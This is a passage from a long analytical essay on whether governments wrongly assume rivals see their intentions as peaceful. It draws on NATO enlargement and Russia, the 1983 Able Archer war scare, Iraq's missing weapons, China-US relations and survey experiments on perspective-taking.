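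There is a good case that this did more harm to Russian opinion than the three new members did, and it suggests that some of Russia's anger was about status. In *Promises Made, Promises Broken*, published by War on the Rocks, Goldgeier writes that in the 1990s the Americans saw themselves as the winners of the Cold War, while Yeltsin thought he had overthrown communism himself and wanted a place in Europe that reflected this. A promise not to attack does not address a government's feeling that it is being ignored. Even so, the Russians did not break off relations altogether. The National Security Archive's documents show that they were still working with NATO on limits to conventional forces while NATO was bombing Belgrade.

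The next round of enlargement gave Western leaders their best reason to think that Russia might drop its opposition. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, wanted to work with President George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Diplomatic Cables Show that Russia Did See NATO Expansion* (Marcetic, 2023) quotes Putin as saying in October 2001 that Russia would reconsider its opposition if NATO became "a political organization" and Russia felt involved. According to an American cable of April 2002, Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's leader, asked Bush to help Putin with "building Russian public opinion to support NATO enlargement". The people in this cable knew that the Russian public disliked enlargement, but they thought that Putin could accept it and wanted to help him win over the public.

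That was a reasonable reading at the time, although Putin had attached conditions. NATO did not become a political organisation. In 2004 it admitted seven more countries, including the former Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Yeltsin had tried in Helsinki to rule out admitting former Soviet republics, though he had also said that "in ten years or something" things might change. Putin protested mildly, but by February 2007 a French official was telling the Americans about a half-hour "harangue" from him on American unilateralism and what he called the anti-Russian nature of enlargement.

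### Burns's cable and the Bucharest summit

In January 2008 Ukraine asked for a Membership Action Plan, NATO's programme for preparing countries to join. Georgia wanted one too. NATO's leaders were to decide at a summit in Bucharest in April.

William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported on the Russian reaction on 1 February in U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Nyet Means Nyet* (2008), which went to recipients including the secretaries of state and defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. Burns wrote that Russia saw encirclement and an effort to undermine its influence. It also feared that the dispute over membership could split Ukraine, where many ethnic Russians opposed joining, and lead to violence or even civil war. Russia would then have to decide whether to intervene, and Burns reported that it hoped to avoid that decision.

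The cable also reports that Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, had said publicly in January that Russia might believe Western statements that NATO was not directed against it, but had to judge military activities "not by stated intentions but by potential". His reasoning shows why the weak form fails, since he was willing to suppose that the West was sincere and still regarded enlargement as a potential military threat.

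Burns thought Russian opposition was both emotional and based on real strategic worries, but he added that painting NATO as an enemy was popular in Russia. He was more direct in an email to Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state. In a passage that Common Dreams reprints, he wrote that offering the plan would look like "throwing down the strategic gauntlet" and would create "fertile soil for Russian meddling in Crimea and eastern Ukraine".

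Allied governments gave similar warnings. Marcetic (2023) cites a cable in which Rolf Nikel, a German security adviser, said that Georgia was "just a bug on the skin of the bear", but that Russians could not separate Ukraine from their own identity. So by the time of the summit, the American government and its main allies knew that Russia objected strongly. Anyone who read these cables and still thought Moscow saw Ukrainian membership as harmless would have had to believe that Russia was feigning its objections and had fooled both Burns and the Germans.

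Not everyone thought Russia would fight over enlargement. Isabelle François, who ran NATO's information office in Moscow, told the embassy that Russia had accepted that Ukraine and Georgia would join eventually and was already planning for it. She thought Russia was resigned to this rather than happy about it. American officials had thought much the same in 1996, and they were right then because Russia was poor and Yeltsin needed Western help. Burns ended his cable by noting that this had changed and that Russia "now feels itself able to respond more forcefully".

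At Bucharest, Bush pressed for the action plan, and Germany and France blocked it. As a compromise, the leaders gave Ukraine and Georgia no plan and no date but declared that both "will become members of NATO". This was probably the worst choice available if the aim was to avoid a fight, because they had told Russia that NATO would one day take in Ukraine but had given Ukraine no protection until then. Russia went to war with Georgia four months later.

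Bucharest looks more like a misjudgement of what Russia would do about its objections than a failure to notice them. The records do not rule out that Bush also hoped to change Putin's mind.

### Two explanations of the war in Ukraine

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded a treaty in which NATO would promise never to expand again. NATO refused, but the United States offered to let Russian inspectors check that missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland held no cruise missiles that could strike Russia. President Joe Biden also said publicly that neither the United States nor NATO was a threat to Russia. The offer of inspections suggests that American officials knew their word alone would not convince Russia.

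John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had argued since 2014 that the West brought on the crisis by trying to bring Ukraine into its camp. In his view, great powers do not tolerate rival alliances on their borders, and the Russians decide for themselves what threatens them. Stephen Walt, of Harvard, has made the case in terms of the security dilemma. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* summarises his argument that even if NATO had no aggressive designs, Russia still had valid reasons to feel threatened, because benign intentions can change. The magazine asks how Americans would react if China formed a "defensive" alliance with Canada and Mexico.

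Documents from the 1990s considerably strengthen this side's case. Yeltsin, Kozyrev and the Russian parliament all objected to enlargement when Russia was trying to become a democracy and wanted American friendship. In 1996 a large majority of deputies, from every party, joined an anti-NATO caucus. It is hard to dismiss all of this opposition as an excuse that Putin thought up later.

Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, and Robert Person, who teaches at the US Military Academy, answer that Putin fears democracy in Ukraine more than he fears NATO. If people so close to Russians in language and history can vote out their rulers, Russians may want to do the same. They point out that Putin's complaints about NATO have risen and fallen. He was fairly relaxed about it in 2001, and his worst quarrels with the West followed popular uprisings such as those in Ukraine in 2004 and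 2014. Other critics of Mearsheimer emphasize Putin's imperial ambitions. Putin wrote in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he has repeatedly questioned whether Ukraine is a real country.

The best evidence for Mearsheimer's critics is that Russian troops moved into Crimea while a 2010 law still kept Ukraine out of military alliances. If Putin was worried about Ukraine joining NATO, he attacked a country that had ruled out membership. Mearsheimer's defenders can reply that protesters had just driven out the president who signed the law, so Putin had reason to think it would not last.

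The two sides agree on little except that better explanations of NATO's intentions would not have prevented the war. Mearsheimer's reason is that explanations do not bind future governments, while McFaul and Person's is that Putin did not expect NATO to attack him. They disagree about whether stopping enlargement would have helped. Mearsheimer thinks it would have, but McFaul and Person think Putin would have found a democratic Ukraine intolerable anyway.

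### Finland as a test

The invasion led to an unplanned test of how Russia reacts to enlargement. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, both applied to join in May 2022. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Finland's 1,340-kilometre border with Russia more than doubled the land border between NATO and Russia, which now runs close to St Petersburg and to Russia's nuclear submarine bases in the Arctic.

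Putin said in May 2022 that Russia had no problem with Finland or Sweden and that their joining NATO posed no direct threat, though he would respond if NATO put military infrastructure there. Russia then sent many of the troops it kept near Finland to fight in Ukraine. A government that expected NATO to attack would have been alarmed by the two countries' joining, and would not usually have moved troops away from the border. Putin behaved as if he knew that NATO would not attack, whereas during the war scare of 1983 some Soviet officials feared that it was about to.

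This is strong evidence against the claim that Russia treats any NATO expansion near its borders as an emergency, but weaker evidence against Mearsheimer's claim about Ukraine. Russia had few troops to spare in 2022, and Putin may have played down a setback he could do nothing about. Finland was also already in the European Union and had trained with NATO for years, so its membership changed less than Ukraine's would have. Since then Putin has said that there *will* be problems with Finland, and Russia has revived its Leningrad military district and begun expanding bases near the border. Russia appears to dislike Finland's membership and to be taking long-term precautions, as Russian intelligence said in 1993 that the country would have to.

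The Finnish case shows that Ukraine mattered to Putin for reasons well beyond its being a neighbour of Russia that might join NATO, but it does not show that he feared democracy. Finland has been a democracy for a century, and few Russians see it as a version of their own country, so McFaul and Person would also expect him to react mildly to its joining NATO. So would anyone who thinks he wants to rebuild an empire with Ukraine at its centre.

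Finland's decision to join NATO also supports what its president told Clinton in 1997. The treaty Russia demanded in December 2021 would have barred Finland from joining. Russia's attack on Ukraine then gave Finns a much stronger reason to join. If Russian leaders assumed Finns could see that Russia posed no danger to them, they were making the same mistake they accused NATO of making.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

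NATO still officially says that it seeks no confrontation with Russia and poses no threat to it, but the American position has changed. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, said that NATO membership for Ukraine was not a realistic outcome of a peace settlement. The National Security Strategy that the White House published that December called for ending "the perception", and preventing "the reality", of NATO as a perpetually expanding alliance. It thus links Russia's impression of NATO to the alliance's expansion, whereas Clinton had tried to change that impression while NATO went on expanding.

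Also in December 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, offered to drop its bid for NATO membership in return for binding security guarantees from the West. If membership had been Russia's main grievance, this offer should have removed most of it. But Russia kept fighting, and in talks that continued into 2026 it still demanded that Ukraine hand over the part of the Donetsk region that Russian troops had failed to capture.

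This favours the view that Putin wanted more than a neutral Ukraine. It is weaker evidence about why he invaded in 2022, because governments often want more after years of war than they did at the start. Putin also had the reason Lavrov gave in 2008 for doubting a promise. An American president who rules out Ukrainian membership cannot bind the next one, and Ukraine has given up neutrality once before. In 1997 Yeltsin asked Clinton for a commitment that would last at least a few years, and Clinton said he could not make one on behalf of NATO.

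## Which other governments have made the same assumption?

Russian leaders repeatedly told Bill Clinton that they objected to his policy, but a decade earlier Ronald Reagan had been slow to see that Soviet leaders might be afraid of his. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Reagan wrote that it took him three years as president to learn, to his surprise, that much of the Soviet leadership was "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". He had always felt that his country's deeds made its good character clear to anyone. He and many of his colleagues assumed that the Russians also thought an American first strike unthinkable.

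This is the strong form of the assumption, and Reagan is unusual in having attributed it to himself. But he published this when the Cold War was ending well and admitting a mistake would do him little harm. His earlier papers fit this account less neatly. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles quotes a diary entry of 18 November 1983 in which Reagan calls the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and thinks "we ought to tell them" that nobody in Washington intends to attack them. He also wonders what they have that anyone would want. By then he no longer thought the Soviets knew the United States was peaceful, but he seems to have hoped that telling them would help.

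The following March, Reagan prepared questions for Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow. One was whether Soviet leaders were really afraid or just "huffing and puffing", according to the National Security Archive, which has published his index cards. Reagan was still unsure of the lesson that his memoir says he had learned by then.

### The war scare of 1983

Reagan wrote that diary entry a week after the end of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some historians think brought the world close to nuclear war. In March he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. New American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defences, described them as a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple.

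Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, the CIA historian Fischer traces this to a 1981 alert and a new collection programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". He thinks memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme. He also finds that the Kremlin played up the danger of war for domestic purposes, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fear was real.

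Able Archer ran from 7 to 11 November. In NATO's scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO staffs practised responding with nuclear strikes, first on cities in Eastern Europe and then deep into Warsaw Pact territory. NATO held the exercise every year, but The World (2015) reports that this one included a full simulated release of nuclear weapons, with dummy bombs realistic enough to fool Soviet spies. The original plan gave major parts to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and involved the president. NATO's planners knew it was all pretend, but Soviet officers had reason to be less sure, because their own side had used exercises in 1968 as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia.

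The story that Moscow nearly panicked comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He recalled seeing telegrams on 8 or 9 November that suggested to him Moscow feared the countdown to war might have begun. Miles points out that four of the main sources for the scare are versions of Gordievsky's recollections. The KGB papers Gordievsky smuggled out show that RYaN existed but do not connect it with the exercise.

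In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said the Soviets had just been "rattling their pots and pans". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots disagreed. As an intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, he had watched Warsaw Pact forces go on higher alert during the exercise and had advised against raising the American alert in response. He protested when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reexamined the matter.

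In its review, finished in February 1990 and kept secret until 2015, the board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It found that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed the Americans were seeking military superiority and might then be tempted to launch a sudden nuclear attack. It also warned that, in intelligence work, it was "an especially grave error" to assume that because Americans knew they would not start a third world war, the Kremlin would believe it too.

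The National Security Archive, which fought for 12 years to get the review released, calls it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. It has also published intelligence reports of unusually high Soviet military activity around the exercise. But the board said only that Soviet military leaders "may have been" seriously concerned about Able Archer itself, and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

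Miles thinks there was no serious scare. Because the KGB's files remain closed, he used East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact records, and found that RYaN was far from operational in 1983 and that the Pact's observers took the exercise calmly. Russian memoirs of the period hardly mention it. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, had told the head of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting.

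Miles has better evidence than the board about what the Soviet leadership believed. The board worked from American records and interviews with American and British officials, so it could show what Western analysts thought the Soviets feared, but it had much less evidence about the Soviets themselves. Some Soviet commanders may still have been alarmed. They could also have raised their alert level as a precaution without expecting an attack.

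If Miles is right, Reagan was closer to the truth when he believed that Soviet leaders did not expect an American first strike than when he later concluded that they did. His original belief would still have been a poor guide to Soviet feelings, because Andropov's worry in 1981 was that the Americans might become strong enough to dictate terms. Similarly, Russian intelligence officers acknowledged in 1993 that NATO did not mean to attack, but they still objected to its enlargement.

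### Saddam Hussein and the weapons he did not have

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving a nuclear programme. Afterwards a team under Charles Duelfer searched the country and questioned captured officials. The Duelfer report (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended.

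Duelfer and the political scientist Stephen Dyson argue in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011) that Saddam thought American intelligence was so good that it must know Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. A leader who believed that would naturally take the American accusations as a pretext. A likewise took B's mobilisation as a pretext, because it assumed B could see that its intentions were peaceful.

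Saddam had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, so he was not a peaceful ruler whom others had misunderstood. He supposedly thought the Americans could see the state of his arsenal, which is a narrower matter than his intentions. But the error is of the same kind, assuming that an adversary knows what one knows oneself, and Madarász's model of information projection covers both cases.

Saddam had some grounds for the belief. In 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. But the inspectors knew that Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly, without keeping proper records, and had lied for years about its biological programme. Iraq truthfully declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons left, but nobody could check the claim.

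Even Iraq's attempts to comply could look like guilt. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the UN Security Council a recording of an Iraqi officer ordering another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records for the American military, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that messages like this reflected an effort to obey the UN. Powell's analysts had watched Iraq deceive inspectors for a decade, and they interpreted the order as a cover-up.

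In 2004 Saddam gave another explanation for his behaviour. He told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, that he had kept inspectors out because he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States might do. On this account he wanted the state of his arsenal to be unclear, which need not conflict with Duelfer and Dyson's argument. If Saddam thought the CIA could see through his bluff and Tehran could not, then bluffing Iran would have seemed to do him no harm in Washington. But he may equally have realised that the Americans were in doubt and accepted their doubt in order to deter Iran, in which case he did not make the assumption.

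The evidence doesn't settle whether Saddam Hussein assumed everyone knew that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Much of it comes from Saddam and his aides in captivity, when they already knew how the war had turned out and had reputations to protect. His decision to let inspectors return in November 2002 suggests that he had at least begun to doubt that everyone knew. Duelfer's team also learned that his generals were surprised when he told them that December that Iraq had no such weapons, and if they didn't know, he had little reason to think that the CIA did.

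Saddam Hussein was partly right to see the dispute over his weapons as a pretext. Removing him had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials wanted to do it whatever the inspectors found. If the United States had known exactly what weapons he had, it would have lost its main public argument for the invasion, but the two governments would still have been in conflict.

### China and the United States

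Claims about what China's present leaders believe rest mostly on what their officials say in public. Historians have no source on them comparable to Reagan's diary or the interrogations of Saddam.

Liff and Ikenberry collected many such statements for *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), a study of military competition in Asia. They found that Chinese officials and state media tended to dismiss foreign worries about China's military growth as attempts to "hype the China threat theory" for ulterior motives. Beijing used the same slogans in 2002, when it spent about a third as much on defence as Japan, and in 2014, when it spent two or three times as much. In 2011 a Chinese naval researcher said China wanted its new aircraft carrier programme only to defend itself better, and called the idea of China as a threat "baseless". When Japan expressed concern, Beijing accused it of seeking an excuse to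 revive its old militarism.

Outsiders saw that China's official defence budget had grown by double digits in every year since 1990 except one, and that its government disclosed little about how it planned to use the new forces. Under its doctrine of "active defence", China will fight only if attacked, but Chinese military writings suggest that almost any affront to its sovereignty might count as an attack. China and Japan claim some of the same islands, so a Japanese officer who understood this policy perfectly could still be alarmed by it, even if Chinese officers sincerely called it defensive.

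Australia is a better test of whether China's intentions were being misread, since it has no territorial dispute with China, trades heavily with it and lies an ocean away. Yet in 2009 its government announced what would have been its largest military build-up since the Second World War. The accompanying white paper warned that China's modernisation could worry its neighbours "if not carefully explained". Liff and Ikenberry conclude that the Australians were reacting more to uncertainty about China than to any direct clash of interests. Beijing might therefore have reassured them somewhat by being more open.

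None of this proves that Chinese leaders thought their harmlessness was obvious. A government that knew how frightening it looked might have said the same things to discourage its neighbours from arming. Others in Beijing may not have cared how China looked. Luo Yuan, a senior Chinese officer, said in 2010 that those who set the defence budget should ignore international opinion.

Liff and Ikenberry think Beijing's treatment of Japan shows the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But Abbe's *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews psychological research in which Americans make this error more readily than East Asians do. In one study of newspaper reports about murders, American journalists focused on the killer's personality, while Chinese journalists paid more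 attention to the situation. If Chinese officials think like the Chinese participants in such research, their harsh reading of Japan probably owes more to politics than to this error.

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that China's leaders genuinely perceive growing American hostility and expect a bigger arsenal to make Washington more willing to live with China's rise. If so, they want Washington to see their missiles as a sign of strength, which is different from assuming that it sees no threat. They may well still misjudge how the missiles look to Americans.

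American officials have also been accused of making this assumption. Under Barack Obama, the United States announced that it would station 2,500 marines in northern Australia and strengthened its alliances across the region. Washington saw these moves as defensive responses to China's growing power, while Beijing saw them as an attempt at containment. He Yafei, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, warned in 2013 that an arms race would be inevitable if the policy continued and security worsened. Liff and Ikenberry show that the two governments interpreted the moves differently, but not that anyone in Washington thought Beijing was reassured.

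Abbe goes further and writes that each side assumes "its good intentions will be self-evident". Abbe bases this on general research into how people think about "us" and "them", not on records of what American or Chinese officials thought about each other's beliefs. The claim is a plausible hypothesis about both governments. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American opinion may be catching up. If that is right, Americans who assume their good intentions are obvious misjudge the other side's view of them by more than Chinese who assume the same.

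### When resolve seemed obvious

Leaders can be just as confident that an enemy sees their determination. Jervis's examples are Britain in 1939 and the United States in 1941, whose enemies expected them to fight for a while and then settle. Jervis explains that such a belief was hard to correct because British leaders could not grasp that Hitler expected them to give up after Poland fell without admitting that their past behaviour could look like a readiness to sacrifice friends. People who think well of themselves do not easily imagine why someone else might not. A government that believes its record is peaceful would face the same difficulty.

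However, the British example is weaker than Jervis suggests. On 22 August 1939, ten days before Germany invaded Poland, Neville Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that it would be a dangerous illusion to expect an early end to a war, even if Germany won on one front. He mentioned the claim that Britain could have prevented the First World War by making its position clearer in 1914, and said he was determined to avoid such a misunderstanding this time. He did not think his resolve was obvious. But Hitler had seen him give way over Czechoslovakia the year before and had little reason to believe the letter.

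Jervis acknowledges that convincing Hitler or the Japanese would have been extremely difficult, because it would have meant proving how a country would behave after years of defeats. He suggests that Franklin Roosevelt could have reminded Japan that America tended to swing between isolation and total war. That might have helped, but Japanese leaders could have dismissed it as something any president would say.

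Theodore Roosevelt made a similar misjudgement about a friendly country when he assumed that the British saw him roughly as he saw himself. In 1907 and 1908 he exaggerated the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. The British thought Roosevelt was the one who needed restraining. Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, considered it fortunate that the president had "such cool-headed people as the Japanese to deal with".

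### The cases that went well

Scholars wrote about these examples because a war broke out, or because someone thought one nearly had. That makes it hard to say how often governments make the assumption, or how much harm it does.

A study of crises alone cannot show whether the assumption makes a crisis more likely. That also requires knowing how often leaders made the assumption when their defensive moves led to no crisis, and nobody has counted those cases. Suppose leaders made the assumption in eight of ten crises, and another hundred defensive moves led to no crisis. If leaders made the assumption in eighty of those hundred, then 9% of the moves made under it ended in a crisis (8 of 88), as did 9% of the others (2 of 22), so the assumption made no difference. If they made it in only ten of the hundred, the figures would be 44% (8 of 18) and 2% (2 of 92), and the assumption would look very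 dangerous.

Governments that have made this assumption would be difficult to count, because nobody writes a memorandum about it when it is correct. When Norway trains troops near Sweden, its ministers presumably assume that the Swedes know they are safe, and the ministers are right. But disasters lead to inquiries, and much of what we know about 1950, 1983 and Iraq comes from investigators who set out to explain a failure and asked questions about misperception that officials had not asked themselves at the time.

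Hindsight also affects which explanation people prefer. Jervis calls the security-dilemma view of the Cold War a "no fault" argument, attractive because it lets both sides be wrong without being wicked. He thinks it could have been a basis for reconciliation if the Soviet Union had survived. Reagan's memoir fits this pattern. By 1990 he was on warm terms with Mikhail Gorbachev, and a story in which two frightened countries had misjudged each other suited them both. That story may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to trust the diary more than the memoir.

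Quite a few leaders and officials did recognise how others saw them. In 1938 Winston Churchill warned a German diplomat to think about where everyone would be after four years of war, not after the first few months. During the Second World War, British officials tried, with some success, to reconstruct how the Germans saw things. Liff and Ikenberry find that China's leaders in the early 2000s were much more sensitive to their neighbours' fears than their successors were, and adopted the slogan "peaceful rise" to calm them. In 1950 Hooker, Jessup and Davies all tried to tell their superiors how the American advance looked from Beijing. Clinton knew how Yeltsin felt about NATO.

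Seeing the problem did not always help, as Chamberlain found. This list is also no more random than the list of failures, but it is long enough to cast doubt on Jervis's claim that statesmen "generally" believe their own intentions are clear. The evidence supports the weaker claim that some leaders have believed this, including at least one president with thousands of nuclear weapons. It also suggests that leaders can gain or lose this belief. Reagan gave it up while in office, and the Chinese government seems to have become less aware of how it looked to others as it grew stronger.

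A fairer test would select decisions without regard to how they turned out. Able Archer would be a good place to begin, because NATO held the exercise every year. The books so far are about 1983, but a historian could also read the planning files for the quiet years and count how often anyone asked how the exercise would look from Moscow.

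## What do experiments on threat and perspective-taking show?

In a survey experiment, political scientists randomly assign people to answer different versions of the same questionnaire. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the difference in wording. This is a more modest test than rerunning 1950 with a president who pays closer attention to Beijing, which is impossible.

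Most of the relevant experiments test whether perspective-taking, which means deliberately working out how a situation looks to someone else, works as a remedy. It should help if governments quarrel because they fail to see how they look to each other. American politicians have liked this idea. According to the Journal of Politics blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, President Biden asked Americans in his inaugural address to "stand in the other person's shoes", and reportedly thought "strategic empathy" essential to foreign policy.

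### Does imagining the rival's view calm people down?

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They found the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma in both countries, but more so among the Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed what people wanted their government to do, but it often led them to favour escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, explains that it moved people toward or away from escalation depending on what they already believed about the adversary.

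Suppose, for example, that two citizens of A imagine themselves as ministers in B, facing A's divisions. One thinks B wants to be left alone, and pictures frightened ministers. The other thinks B wants to take the mountain passes, and pictures ministers planning to seize them before A gets any stronger. Both have sincerely tried to see the situation from B's side, but the second now has a more vivid reason to send reinforcements.

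In the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek say that perspective-taking "can backfire" when people see a threat to their identity or goals. That is a fair description if the aim is to reduce escalation, but preferring escalation is not always a mistake. If B is greedy, the second citizen has understood B well, and the reinforcements would also be right under the deterrence model. The experiment shows which policies people prefer after taking the rival's perspective, but it cannot show whether they understood the rival correctly.

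Abbe reviews psychological research showing that Americans tend to project their own point of view onto others, while East Asians adopt other viewpoints more flexibly and usually gain more from doing so in negotiations. Kertzer and his colleagues found Chinese respondents more prone to security-dilemma thinking than Americans, which is puzzling given this research. Perhaps a general skill at seeing other viewpoints does not help much with a country one already distrusts. Abbe describes a similar paradox, in which competition makes it more important to read the other side accurately but also amplifies bias.

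There is some evidence on the other side. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, reanalyses survey and experimental data from China and the United States and reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. However, little of that effect came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently.

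Perspective-taking looks somewhat more useful for questions about treaties. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) surveyed 6,292 people in the United States in three waves and asked some of them to take the perspective of the leader of China or India before giving their own view of an international agreement. In the conference version (Casler and Groves, 2021), the agreement would have required the United States either to cut its carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons.

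The exercise raised support for the agreements modestly, and the whole gain came from people with weak attachments to a political party. This held for both countries and both subjects. Casler and Groves had expected something similar, because strong partisans hold their opinions more firmly. They had also expected less change among Democrats, who already tended to favour international cooperation. In their post for the Journal of Politics blog, they call the overall effect "marginal" but describe quite a large shift among independents and moderate Republicans.

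They also found that people who described themselves as empathetic were considerably more likely to support the treaties. But asking people to be empathetic barely changed average support, so the correlation doesn't show that a more empathetic public would want more cooperation. Perhaps a single instruction is too weak to produce much empathy. Or a generally cooperative outlook may lead people both to think of themselves as empathetic and to like treaties, in which case teaching empathy might change little.

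Further tests suggested that the exercise worked mainly by making people feel warmer toward the other country, and that strategic calculation contributed little. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about the assumption that one's peaceful intentions are evident, because an American can come to like China slightly more without noticing that China might be afraid of the United States.

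### Reminding people that the other side is afraid too

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested something closer to the assumption. They ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and reminded respondents of factors that scholars expect to make a security dilemma less severe. Some reminders concerned nuclear weapons, economic ties between the two countries, or whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Another pointed out that each side's precautions alarm the other.

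None of these reminders easily reduced the threat people perceived. Bell and Quek conclude that security-dilemma thinking is fairly hard to change, at least between the United States and China.

The failure of the last reminder is surprising if people generally assume that the rival knows it is safe. In the example of A and B, learning about B's doubts would have cut A's estimate of the probability that B was greedy from 71% to 24%.

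Respondents may have already known that the other country felt threatened, and so learned nothing new from the reminder. If so, the assumption is less common among the public than the theory suggests, and there is no point in telling people that the rival is afraid. Alternatively, respondents may have accepted the point and still felt threatened, which would be reasonable, since a frightened rival can still be dangerous. In that case, telling people about the rival's fear might at least stop them from treating its precautions as proof of greed, even if they still want strong defences.

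The experiment also tested only a brief reminder in a questionnaire, which has to compete with years of news about the other country. People might still respond to something more substantial, such as watching the rival withdraw its troops.

### Why trying to understand is different from succeeding

In all these experiments, the researchers could see whether perspective-taking changed people's opinions, but not whether it made those opinions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure in international politics because nobody has the right answers to compare opinions against. Historians still disagree about what Mao feared in October 1950, even with Chinese and Soviet records.

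Landau-Wells avoided this problem by choosing a subject on which she could collect the right answers herself. She recruited 839 Americans, after a pilot study of 297, and assigned each to either climate change or illegal immigration. Everyone first rated how dangerous the issue was, from 0 to 100. Half then said how relevant nine concerns were to them, such as physical harm, financial loss or a loss of status for their group, and how strongly they felt each of ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions on behalf of "other people who are worried" about the issue.

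The worried people disagreed among themselves, so their average would have been a poor standard for judging guesses. Landau-Wells took the ratings of everyone who had put the danger at 50 or more and reduced the nine concerns to three underlying dimensions, which captured at least three-quarters of the variation. She then drew a boundary around their answers in this three-dimensional space. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate, because a worried person could plausibly have given it. For each guess outside, she measured its distance from the nearest edge.

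She also needed to know how well someone would do by guessing, so she had a computer generate 500 sets of random answers, each as large as the real set, and scored them the same way.

On average, the guessers did better than random answers, but the whole advantage came from those who themselves thought the issue was dangerous. The others did no better than chance, and in many cases worse, though their wrong guesses missed by less than the random answers did.

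The same people could hit the target less often than random answers and still land closer to it. Someone throwing darts blindfolded at a large target on the wall of a hall will sometimes hit it, but the other darts will land all over the hall. Someone who throws carefully but is mistaken about where the target is may put every dart just outside its edge. Those darts all miss, but their closeness to the target shows that the thrower was aiming. Landau-Wells similarly concludes that these participants did make an effort, but had the wrong picture of the people they were trying to understand.

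If leaders can try to understand the other side's view and fail, then misperception is not good evidence that they didn't try, and advice to try harder may do little good. Scholars often blame misperception on leaders not bothering to consider the other side's view.

Sharing the belief that an issue was dangerous multiplied the odds of an accurate guess by two to three. If half of the people who saw little danger guessed accurately, two-thirds to three-quarters of those who saw danger would. Party and ideology did not explain the difference. A Republican who worried about climate change would likely understand other worried people better than a Democrat who did not.

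Landau-Wells could not randomly assign people to find an issue dangerous, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that she did not measure. The successful group also may not have been especially good at perspective-taking. As she points out, they would have been answering about themselves if the draw had gone differently. They could have done well by reporting their own worries, which is the projection Madarász describes, applied to people who happened to be similar to them.

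She also tested whether thinking about other people's feelings first helps. Half of those guessing rated the emotions before the concerns, but this did not make them significantly more accurate. With only about a hundred people in each of her eight groups, she could have missed a modest benefit.

The ministers who sent two divisions to the frontier are like the people who guessed badly, because they do not think the divisions are dangerous. If asked to work out what B is worried about, they may try sincerely and still get it wrong. Landau-Wells draws this connection herself, and expects effort alone to help little when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous, as they do in a security dilemma.

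In one respect her participants had an easier task than the ministers. The questionnaire told them that other people were worried, so they only had to work out why. A government that assumes its peaceful intentions are evident does not realise that its neighbour is worried. The participants also had a large group of people to understand, whereas a government usually has to understand a handful of people in the rival's leadership, whose views may all be much alike.

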